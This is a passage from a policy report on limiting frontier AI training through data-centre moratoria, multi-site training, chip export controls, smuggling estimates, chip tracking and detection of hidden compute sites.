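Most of these politicians want to protect households from higher bills and communities from pollution. At the November event, Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine spoke of rising costs, a strained grid and dirty air and water, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). New York's pause has similar aims. Burns (2026) reports in *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation* that the state's legislators have set aside, for now, a bill that would make large data centres buy at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030.

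Sanders is unusual because he also wants to slow AI itself. His bill quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will "wipe us out". Purser thinks his concern is sincere, but she notes that his public statement on the bill began with the environment and electricity prices and ended with AI safety.

The supporters' motive determines what would satisfy them. A developer can meet complaints about electricity bills by paying for its own power station, and complaints about pollution by using clean energy, but neither makes the training run smaller. In March 2026 several technology companies signed pledges at the White House to build, bring or buy their own power. Two bills take the same approach. The GRID Savings Act would make data centres of 150 MW or more pay for the grid upgrades they need. The GRID Act, which Hawley introduced with the Democrat Richard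 Blumenthal, would keep new sites of 20 MW or more off the grid, so they would need their own supply.

The GRID Act and the Sanders bill share a threshold of 20 MW, but the first could lead to enormous AI sites with private power stations, and the second would stop them. The threshold probably comes from American electricity rules, which have long treated power stations above 20 MW as large, and it is unrelated to the size at which a training run becomes dangerous.

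Measures to control costs have come closer to passing than a moratorium has. The House voted by a large majority for a bill that would make state regulators consider charging data centres for the costs they cause, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). Trump said he would have signed it, but Senate Democrats blocked it as too weak.

### Objections and replies

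Purser's main objection is that developers would build elsewhere. Singapore paused new data centres between 2019 and 2022, and technology companies put billions of dollars into nearby countries. Epoch AI's figures support her. A site at Nusajaya in Malaysia, across the water from Singapore, was due to reach 490,000 H100-equivalents in October 2026, and one on the Indonesian island of Batam had 84,000 by April.

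The United States would be harder to replace than Singapore, at least for a few years. Purser cites a forecast that data-centre capacity in the Middle East will grow from 1,000 to 3,300 MW in five years, while the three largest American AI sites already have about 2,800 MW between them. But a single project in the United Arab Emirates could have the equivalent of two million H100s by 2028, twice as many as Abilene. A moratorium that did nothing about exports might therefore delay the largest runs by only a year or two.

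Supporters of a national pause accept that projects move, and see this as a reason to act federally. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* gives the example of a project that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line. A federal law would prevent this within the United States, and the Sanders bill's export clause is meant to deal with sites abroad. But that clause restricts chips, so it would be subject to the same enforcement difficulties as other chip restrictions. Purser also objects that the clause would use America's influence over the chip supply for domestic aims such as union jobs, rather than to negotiate with other governments about AI safety.

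Industry groups and some Democrats worry most about China. Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey told Long and Webb that a blanket moratorium would hand AI over to China. The Sanders bill does little to address this concern. It cites the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic in support of a pause, but both made their support conditional on other countries slowing down too. The bill could keep American hardware out of Chinese data centres, but it could not stop China from building them with its own chips.

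Others think banning construction is the wrong approach. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls moratoria a "policy sledgehammer" based on arbitrary ceilings. Turner Lee and West, in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, want governments to hold the companies accountable. From the left, Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) argues that blocking construction is a tempting shortcut that will not bring AI under democratic control. Sanders replies that slowing down would give the country time to understand AI's effects on jobs, privacy and human survival. One reader of Purser's essay defended the bill as a way to build a coalition because it introduces people who worry about utility bills and pollution to the larger risks of AI.

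The critics are right that a pause makes AI safer only if somebody uses the time. But the rules they prefer also take time to write, and the computing power of the largest site doubles every seven months. A pause in construction might be worthwhile for that reason alone, provided it covered enough of the world and Congress wrote the rules.

### The five questions applied to power and site size

| Question | Power | Size of a site |
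|---|---|---|
| Must everyone pass this point? | Everyone needs electricity, but not from the grid | Only in places that have adopted a limit |
| Does the object itself stop what is too large? | Transformers and lines limit megawatts, but not operations | No, officials must refuse permits and inspect sites |
| Can size be measured from outside? | Yes, with a meter, or roughly from the cooling plant | Yes for buildings, less easily for ownership and use |
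| How slow and costly is it to raise the limit? | Often years for a new connection, less with on-site turbines | As fast as legislators or a governor can change the rule |
| Can the thing be divided? | Yes, among several connections | Yes, among several sites or owners |

Of the items in this table, a substation is the most like a lock wall, because a site can't draw more power than its transformers and lines can carry, whatever its owner promises, and enlarging them takes time. But the owner can install better chips each year and train a larger model with the same power connection. A government that relied on grid connections to cap training would therefore have to keep lowering the power limit while utilities and federal regulators were working to raise it.

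A law limiting the size of a site can include rules that an electrical transformer's capacity could not enforce, such as the Sanders bill's ban on upgrades. Its weakness is that a developer could divide the computing among several smaller sites. With chips like those at Abilene, six separate 20 MW sites could together perform 5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, as many as the largest known training run used. Whether they could do so as a single run depends on the network links between them.

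## Training one model across several sites

Six 20-megawatt sites could train one large model instead of six smaller ones only if their chips kept exchanging results throughout the run. Developers used to keep each run in one building for this reason. Faster links between buildings and training methods that exchange results less often have since made it easier to split a run across sites.

### Why one building

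The simplest way to divide a run is data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model, processes its share of a large batch of text, and calculates how every parameter should change to improve the predictions. Before the next step, the groups average these proposed changes, called gradients, so that their copies stay identical. A large run can repeat this more than a million times.

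There is one gradient for every parameter. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, the groups must exchange

10^12 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes = 16 trillion bits

at every step. Over a link that carries one trillion bits per second (1 Tbit/s), this takes 16 seconds. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* allows about five seconds of computation per step in its plan for a very large run. If the chips had to stop during each exchange, they would be idle for 16 of every 21 seconds, and a run of 100 days would take 420.

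All the groups also have to wait for the last message to arrive. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo et al., 2026), which describes the largest training clusters of OpenAI and Microsoft, reports that the slowest messages largely determine the speed of very large runs of this kind.

The main problem is the capacity of the link between sites, so a developer can either build a bigger link or exchange less data. Distance matters less, because a signal in optical fibre takes five milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres, a thousandth of a five-second training step.

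### Linked buildings and campuses

The leading developers have mostly built bigger links. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 in several. Meta's engineers used data parallelism between buildings, because chips can send the gradients for one layer of the model while calculating those for another. They kept methods that need constant communication, such as splitting a single multiplication among several chips, within one part of a building. As a result, only 11.3 per cent of the traffic passed between buildings.

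Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio now runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several buildings as a single machine. In *Inside Prometheus* (2026), Lee, Bayani and colleagues report that Meta trained its Muse models there, and that the system did useful work more than 85 per cent of the time during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. This is training at frontier scale. According to Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026), the links between two of its data-centre regions can carry 16,000 to 48,000 Tbit/s. At the lower speed, sending 2 terabytes would take a thousandth of a second.

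Other developers have done something similar, but have published less about it. SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training* reports that Google trained Gemini 1 Ultra in several data centres. According to Lockwood's *Multicluster training*, OpenAI has confirmed that it used more than one cluster for GPT-4.5. These clusters may have been close together, since Lockwood also quotes an OpenAI paper that describes the machines in a large synchronous job as co-located.

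Limited power is a major reason for spreading training across sites. Li and colleagues write that grid constraints prevent single locations from supporting hundreds of thousands of chips working in step. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks that span regions. Smaller companies can now buy such a network. In October 2026 WhiteFiber began selling the use of two data centres 83 kilometres apart as one cluster, according to *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026). WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) puts the link's speed at 136 Tbit/s, enough to send 2 terabytes in 0.12 seconds.

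Longer distances also look manageable. Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart and reached over 96 per cent of single-site speed, according to AIgazine's *Decentralized AI Training*. The model was large, but a speed test doesn't require a full training run. Microsoft says its network between AI data centres can carry up to 400 Tbit/s.

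Epoch AI worked out what a far larger run would need. Its plan uses 10 gigawatts of power at 23 sites in the eastern and midwestern United States, each next to a gas power station with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. Fibre 4,800 kilometres long joins the sites in a ring. In 100 days they could complete a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the largest known one. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, so with links of 6,000 Tbit/s each exchange takes

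(72 × 10^12 × 16 bits) ÷ (6 × 10^15 bits per second) + 0.024 s ≈ 0.22 s

where the last term is the signal's travel time. Even if none of this overlapped with computation, it would lengthen the run by less than 5 per cent. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres. Nobody has built this network, and the plan assumes that engineers can keep 23 sites working in step for months. But neither physics nor the price of fibre seems to rule it out.

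### Exchanging updates less often

Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) took the other approach in *DiLoCo* (short for "distributed low-communication"), which lets each site train alone for many steps between exchanges.

1. All M sites start with the same parameters, θ.

2. Each site takes H ordinary training steps on its own share of the data, without contacting the others. These are the local steps.

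3. Each site works out how far its parameters have moved, and the sites average the results: Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θ_m), where θ_m stands for the parameters at site m after its local steps.

4. An outer update uses Δ to change θ. Every site receives the new θ and starts the next round.

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00 and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.80. The average change is a decrease of 0.15, so plain averaging would set the parameter to 0.85. DiLoCo's outer update also uses momentum, which carries over part of the change from earlier rounds and gives much better models than plain averaging. If those earlier rounds were also lowering the parameter, it would end up somewhat below 0.85.

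With an exchange every 100 steps, the 16 seconds in the earlier example average 0.16 seconds per step. The next table applies the same calculation to other links. The home connection figure comes from Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*, and the 5 Gbit/s link comes from a Google experiment described below.

| Link | Speed | Time to send 2 terabytes | Average per step, exchanging every 100 steps |
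|---|---|---|---|
| Home connection, upload | 60 Mbit/s | 3.1 days | 44 minutes |
| Google's 2026 experiment, at most | 5 Gbit/s | 53 minutes | 32 seconds |
| Worked example | 1 Tbit/s | 16 seconds | 0.16 seconds |
| WhiteFiber | 136 Tbit/s | 0.12 seconds | 0.001 seconds |
| Meta, between regions, at least | 16,000 Tbit/s | 0.001 seconds | 0.00001 seconds |

The original method leaves the link unused for 99 steps and then sends everything at once, so its peak traffic is far above the average. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the parameters into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues. A trillion-parameter model that exchanged its fragments evenly over 100 steps of five seconds would need a link of only 32 Gbit/s.

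Until April 2026, sites still had to wait for one another. That month, Google published *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026), which describes a version with a central program that collects fragments from whichever sites are ready and gives the others a short grace period. If one site breaks down, the rest keep training.

### What the experiments found

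In 2023 DiLoCo with eight groups of chips matched conventional training while communicating 500 times less. In larger experiments in 2026, the Decoupled DiLoCo Team trained a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, again with eight groups. The model averaged 69.8 per cent on text benchmarks and 58.8 per cent on image benchmarks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 per cent for a conventionally trained model. The team found similarly close scores in models of up to 9 billion parameters. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that in simulations with eight data centres, the new method needed 0.84 Gbit/s and the conventional one needed 198 Gbit/s.

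In one experiment, a team trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight groups of chips spread across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Training was about as fast as with all the chips in one data centre. Conventional training over the same links was more than ten times slower, though the team calls this comparison somewhat contrived, since a company planning such a run would reserve more bandwidth.

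The method has limits. Storing each exchanged number in 4 bits instead of 16 hardly affected a small model, but using 2 bits raised its error by 32 per cent. With 16 groups instead of 8, a small model's average score on image benchmarks fell from 37.6 to 33.6 per cent. The team also cites a study by Acker and colleagues, whose version of DiLoCo did worse than conventional training.

The biggest uncertainty is whether the method will work at larger scale. The 5-billion-parameter run took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP (6 × parameters × tokens), roughly a 17,000th of the largest known run. The evidence so far is encouraging but thin. A 2-billion-parameter model trained with the method did slightly worse than a conventionally trained one after 26 billion tokens, and slightly better after 1.3 trillion. Meta has so far been cautious. Li and colleagues say they consider only methods that lose no information,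 because the alternatives could make it harder for their coworkers to improve and debug models.

Developers might adopt the method even if no law limited the size of a site, because it works well when chips fail. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year, or one failure every 26 seconds across the system. Conventional training that could continue without the broken chips achieved 58 per cent of its potential useful work, while the new method achieved 88 per cent. The assumed failure rate is high. Meta reports one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours on Prometheus, or about one every five years for each GPU, so the benefit there would be smaller.

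Data Center Richness predicts that scattered computing power will supplement the giant clusters, not replace them. This fits the evidence so far, although Google's tests show no obvious reason why training across sites would stop working at a larger scale.

### Other continents and volunteers

Sites on different continents could use the same methods. A large company could connect an American site to a European one with a tiny share of a transatlantic cable such as MAREA, which can carry 200 Tbit/s, more than 6,000 times the 32 Gbit/s in the example above. The known runs of this kind are much smaller than frontier runs. The start-up Prime Intellect pretrained INTELLECT-1 on machines around the world, but that model has 10 billion parameters, a hundredth as many as the trillion-parameter model used as an example here.

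Volunteers with home computers have a much harder task. At 60 Mbit/s, one exchange for a model the size of INTELLECT-1 would take 44 minutes. The machines also differ in speed, and their owners can switch them off at any time. Epoch AI still considers training over the internet technically feasible at frontier scale, and estimates that the compute used by such projects is growing about twentyfold a year. The compute of leading models grows about fivefold, so the gap shrinks by a factor of four each year. At that pace, closing a thousandfold gap would take five years. Epoch AI doubts that these projects will gather enough computing power this decade.

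A cap on site size is therefore easiest to get around for companies that already own several large data centres and can lay fibre between them.

### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread out

After pretraining, developers improve a model with reinforcement learning. Many copies of the model attempt problems, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests. A grader scores the attempts, and a separate group of chips called the trainer adjusts the model's parameters to make successful approaches more likely.

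The copies don't need to communicate with one another while they work, and they send back only text and scores. A million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, at four bytes per token, come to 40 gigabytes, which a 1 Tbit/s link can carry in a third of a second. The trainer also has to send out the updated parameters, which take up 2 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model, but the copies can keep working with a slightly older version until the new one arrives. If that version is too old, their attempts become less useful for training.

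A site that only generates attempts can also be very small. A trillion parameters at two bytes each fit in the memory of 32 H100s, which draw about 45 kilowatts, far below the 20-megawatt threshold in the Sanders bill. The trainer still needs fast links, but Epoch AI expects that much of the computing power of a 10-gigawatt cluster would go to generating attempts and artificial training data. As that share grows, a limit on any one site restricts the whole process less.

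### What is left of a cap on site size

Six 20-megawatt sites with Abilene's chips could match the largest known training run if they were connected by links of 64 Tbit/s, less than half the speed of the link WhiteFiber sells. This assumes that they train a trillion-parameter model in the conventional way and that each exchange between sites takes a quarter of a second. Laying fibre in a 500-kilometre ring would cost about $27 million at Epoch AI's estimate of $53,000 per kilometre, while the chips would cost billions. A cap of 20 megawatts per site would therefore not have prevented a run as large as the largest known one.

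Splitting a training run across several sites would make it more difficult. Every extra site needs its own permits, staff and power supply, and every link between sites can fail. Epoch AI thinks companies would prefer one large campus if they could get the power, partly because a future training method might need more communication than distant sites can provide. The difficulty would also increase with the size of the run. A 10-gigawatt run divided among 20-megawatt sites would need 500 sites, far more than the 16 groups in Google's largest published test.

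Linked sites can do the work of one large data centre, just as several smaller ships can carry one large ship's cargo, but they don't reduce the total chips and power needed. The six sites would still need chips equal to about 146,000 H100s and 120 megawatts for their computing equipment, plus a little more to make up for any time lost in communication. A limit on the total number of chips or total power available to a developer would therefore still restrict the run, wherever the chips were. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) also concludes that export controls remain relevant even if training becomes scattered.

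A law could add up the capacity of linked sites, as the Sanders bill might do with its phrase "otherwise connected". Such a rule would work best against conventional training, which needs exceptionally large links between sites. DiLoCo makes it much less useful, because Google's experiment needed no more bandwidth than existing connections between data centres can provide.

### Whether outsiders could still find a scattered run

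Large training runs spread across several sites would probably remain visible for some years. Each site in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt plan would be among the larger data centres in the world today, with cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. The fibre connecting the sites would also leave a record in permits and contracts. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel, who says Microsoft alone has signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres.

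Critics doubt that this visibility will last. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of proposals for monitoring AI through its chips, calls the assumption that frontier training happens in identifiable central clusters "increasingly fragile" and warns that frontier runs could become harder to detect within a decade. Kryś and colleagues add that a scattered run might also be harder to shut down. The review also describes a broader objection from Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control of distributed computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best.

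Mueller's objection is overstated for the largest runs, since a government can watch a few hundred large sites without controlling every computer. It is more convincing for runs of a fixed size. With Abilene's chips, a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days needs about 24 megawatts, which a developer could divide among twelve sites of 2 megawatts. Each could fit inside an ordinary commercial data centre, and more efficient chips will reduce the power needed. The public database in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* focuses on large sites and would probably miss these smaller ones.

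Outsiders can't tell from photographs which data centres are training the same model, even if they can see every building. Fast dedicated links between sites would be a clue, but companies also use them to copy data and serve customers. An inspector would need information from the operators or the chips to establish that several sites are working on one run.

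## Moving, renting and hiding chips

Unlike a canal lock, which stays in one known place, an AI chip works anywhere with electricity and cooling. Its owner can sell it, ship it abroad or let somebody on another continent use it remotely.

### What a chip is worth and what it weighs

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, or about $34,000 a chip, according to press reports that Epoch AI quotes. One of Nvidia's 72-chip racks weighs about 1.4 tonnes and would be worth some $2.4 million at that price. If all of Megaspeed's chips were in such racks, the racks would weigh about 2,600 tonnes in total, or 5 per cent of the load that a Panamax bulk carrier can take through the canal. They would be worth around $1,700 a kilogram, so transport would add little to their cost, even by air.

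Any H100 can replace any other, so a black-market buyer gets the same performance as a legal customer. The chips also have many lawful uses, such as serving customers, running scientific simulations and training models, so a company that owns thousands of them is not necessarily doing anything wrong.

### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

American export controls are the best test so far of whether a government can keep track of chips after the first sale. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world stock at the time. It is four and a half times the number needed to complete the largest known training run in 100 days, though the chips are spread among many buyers.

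Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways and blended the results. For the first, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It adjusted this upwards for undetected smuggling, and downwards for false allegations and chips that never reached China, and got about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each sold in a year, which gave about 700,000.

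Both methods depend on numbers that nobody has measured well. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have detected between 10 and 80 per cent of the smuggling, with 25 per cent as its central guess. It based that guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble chip smuggling. For 2024, the second method assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each moving between about 200 and 12,000 chips.

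Much of the second method comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though the researchers called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, later extended CNAS's estimate to 2025.

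| H100-equivalents smuggled | 2024 | 2025 | Total to end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| Zakaria | uses the CNAS figure | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates are fairly close, but they share so many assumptions that their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. Customs records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At $34,000 a chip, the difference would pay for about 94,000 chips. Two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but seldom by a factor of six.

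### Prosecutions and the Senate hearing

In the largest case, prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed most of them on to China. According to the indictment, $510 million worth arrived there in April and May 2025. Nvidia's staff could account for only about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. On 8 December 2026, CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* reported that the head of a Chinese electronics company had been indicted for conspiring to divert servers with Nvidia chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and courts have not yet ruled on most of these allegations. One of the few cases to end in a plea deal involved 1,776 H100s.

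Nvidia had long denied that smugglers were getting its best chips into China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly admitted it for the first time before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said that Nvidia follows the export rules but cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into machines that they sell to data centres and cloud companies, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Nvidia became suspicious of Megaspeed when the company would not let visiting staff inspect servers still in their boxes, and stopped selling to it in June 2025.

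By then Megaspeed already had the chips. A canal official who doubts a ship's measurements can keep it out of the lock until someone checks them, but a chip maker usually finds out about a bad customer after delivery. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, has too few staff to follow chips through many countries, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The Chinese police don't help, because reselling the chips is legal in China.

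### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer can also use American chips without importing any. Its engineers send their data and software to a data centre in another country, train the model on the chips there, and download the parameters. At the December hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, mentioned reports that Chinese developers were doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

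Unlike smuggling, renting chips has mostly been legal under American law. In April 2026 Epoch AI described such rentals as generally permitted if the customer was not on a sanctions list and did not use the chips for a forbidden purpose. The November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies is stricter, but it controls only the export of chips. A cloud company that installed its chips before the rule exports nothing when it takes on a new customer, so it can probably still rent out many of them.

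*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million H100-equivalents are available for anyone to rent. It starts with the 20 million or so sold from 2022 to 2025, then subtracts sales to China, sales to companies that do not rent out chips, and capacity that leading American developers have reserved. A training run as large as the largest known one would need only 1.6 per cent of the 9 million for 100 days. The number that Chinese companies actually use is much harder to establish.

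ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses this capacity unless cloud companies identify their customers, as banks must. Requiring this could work better than the controls on smuggling, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time. With the chips on sale today, no government can remotely switch off a smuggled chip.

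### Registers and inspections

One remedy is a register that lists every advanced chip by serial number, with its owner and location. In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory compare eight proposals for enforcing international agreements on AI. Seven of the eight include such a register. Officials would start each entry at the chip factory and update it as the chip went through packaging, sale and installation. The Bureau of Industry and Security currently has no information on where exported chips are, according to TechSpot.

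A register makes inspections far more powerful, because an inspector can pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. If a share f of a company's chips is missing and the inspector checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one missing is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips were missing, f would be 0.37, and a check of ten chips would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If 1 per cent were missing, the inspector would have to check about 300 chips for a 95 per cent chance. Large-scale smuggling should therefore be easy to catch at any site that lets inspectors in, as long as the inspectors choose which chips to check and the owner cannot alter the serial numbers.

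Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who once designed chips, told Reuters that he was planning a bill under which chips without a proper export licence would not start up. This would be much closer to a lock wall than any inspection would be, because the chip itself would stop the unlicensed user.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

Foster also wanted chips to report where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip replies using a secret key that identifies it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. No signal can outrun light, which covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so

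greatest possible distance = round-trip time ÷ 2 × 200 km per millisecond

Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply after 6 milliseconds. The chip is at most 600 kilometres away. The nearest part of mainland China is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be there. (A cautious official would allow for radio links, which are about half as fast again as fibre, but even then the limit is only 900 kilometres.)

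A slow reply proves much less, because a chip that takes 30 milliseconds to respond could be 3,000 kilometres away in China, or it could be in Malaysia on a slow network. Every millisecond of delay in equipment along the way adds 100 kilometres to the calculated limit. The method therefore needs servers fairly close to the chips. Tim Fist, a former engineer cited by TechSpot, says it can identify the country a chip is in. It may be unable to do so near a land border.

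*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, still calls tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked it to confirm this. The CAIS Action Fund, which lobbies for AI safety laws, objects that trade groups want the technology proven worldwide before anyone may deploy it worldwide.

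Nvidia already has location software. According to Parameter, customers install it on their machines, and it works out their position from network data and shows it on a dashboard. It helps honest companies track their equipment, but it is voluntary, so smugglers can choose not to install it. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) notes that reporters have asked Nvidia about its Fleet Intelligence software in connection with the proposed tracking rules.

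Even a mandatory and accurate system would leave gaps. A chip that is switched off or disconnected cannot reply, so officials would have to visit the sites of chips that stopped replying. A chip in Malaysia would also give the same reply whether a Malaysian university or a Chinese AI company was renting it.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Foster was among the sponsors of the House version. The bill would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the department a year after the bill becomes law to impose this requirement.

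Under the bill, the department could choose inspections or statements by the companies themselves instead of location checks by signal delay. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits and does not mention surprise visits, so a dishonest owner would have time to prepare. Rehman acknowledges having no legal training, but the point is sound because the calculation for random checks above assumes that the owner cannot borrow chips for the day.

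The Chip Security Act is closer to becoming law than any other proposal described here. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes it and two other measures on chips. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the House could vote within days. One of the other measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell series for at least 18 months (The Business Times, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). Nvidia successfully lobbied against a similar measure in 2025, but Jensen Huang's testimony has since turned members of both parties against the company.

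None of this would cap the largest training runs, because the Chip Security Act applies to chips abroad and most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. A government that wanted a worldwide limit would need the same information about American chips.

### Whether a large site could stay hidden

Sastry and colleagues called large training clusters detectable because of their size and power use. Researchers at Anthropic's in-house institute were much more pessimistic in June 2026, writing in *When AI builds itself* that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Anthropic says it would probably slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, so its decision would depend heavily on whether anyone can check.

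The two claims only partly overlap, because Sastry and colleagues meant the computing cluster and Anthropic meant the training run. A missile silo has one purpose, so finding one shows what it is for, whereas a data centre has many lawful uses. Anthropic's comparison is therefore right for a run inside a known data centre. Anthropic doesn't estimate how large an unknown data centre could be, but others have tried.

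The table combines the descriptions in Koopmanschap and Barten with the amount of training each site could do at 40 per cent of peak speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What an outsider could notice | In 100 days | In a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 130 MW | a very large cooling plant | 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | cooling equipment too big for the building | 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
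| 1,000 | about 1 MW | coolers like those on a hospital or hotel | 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | almost nothing, as it fits in a 12-metre container | 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is trying to hide them. Detection quickly gets harder below that size. They cannot rule out that an owner could deliberately hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000, though they think this would be difficult at the upper end. The 10,000 figure depends on a single study, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in satellite images but missed all four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably do better.

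A hidden site at the bottom of this range could pass 10^26 FLOP in a year. In 100 days, one at the top could do two-thirds as much computation as the largest known training run. A hidden site could therefore break a fixed limit quite easily, but overtaking the leading developers would require one of the largest sites that anyone thinks could be hidden.

Electricity use might reveal smaller sites than satellites can. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, studied groups of 16 H100s, the largest that one proposed treaty would leave unregistered. With cooling, such a group draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes. Most businesses use far less power when they are closed. In one sample of buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts, only 0.8 per cent had demand as steady as that of an AI site, so a utility could identify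 suspicious buildings and send someone to inspect them.

Utilities have done this before. In the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing power at up to 4,000 sites, each using about as much as 16 H100s. The provincial utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the amount its meters recorded, and cut the theft by more than 80 per cent. Parshall accepts that grid data would not expose every site. He estimates that in many scenarios, finding the rest would take roughly 30,000 physical inspections a year, about as many as American workplace-safety officials carry out.

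Splitting a run among many small sites makes each one harder to find but gives investigators more chances. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days needs about 29,000 H100s, or more than 1,800 groups of 16. If investigators had an independent 1-in-600 chance of finding any given group, they would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. They would still have to trace the others before the run finished. Parshall aims for discovery within two years, but a 100-day run could finish long before that deadline.

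His method also needs the utilities to cooperate. That is a reasonable assumption when a private company is hiding chips from its own government, but a government hiding a training run from its rivals would control the electricity records too. Foreign inspectors would then depend on satellites, spies and informers. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think human sources could be ready in less than a year. They also warn that a state might keep a secret site off the grid by powering it with a reactor like those on aircraft carriers.

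### Chips already sold

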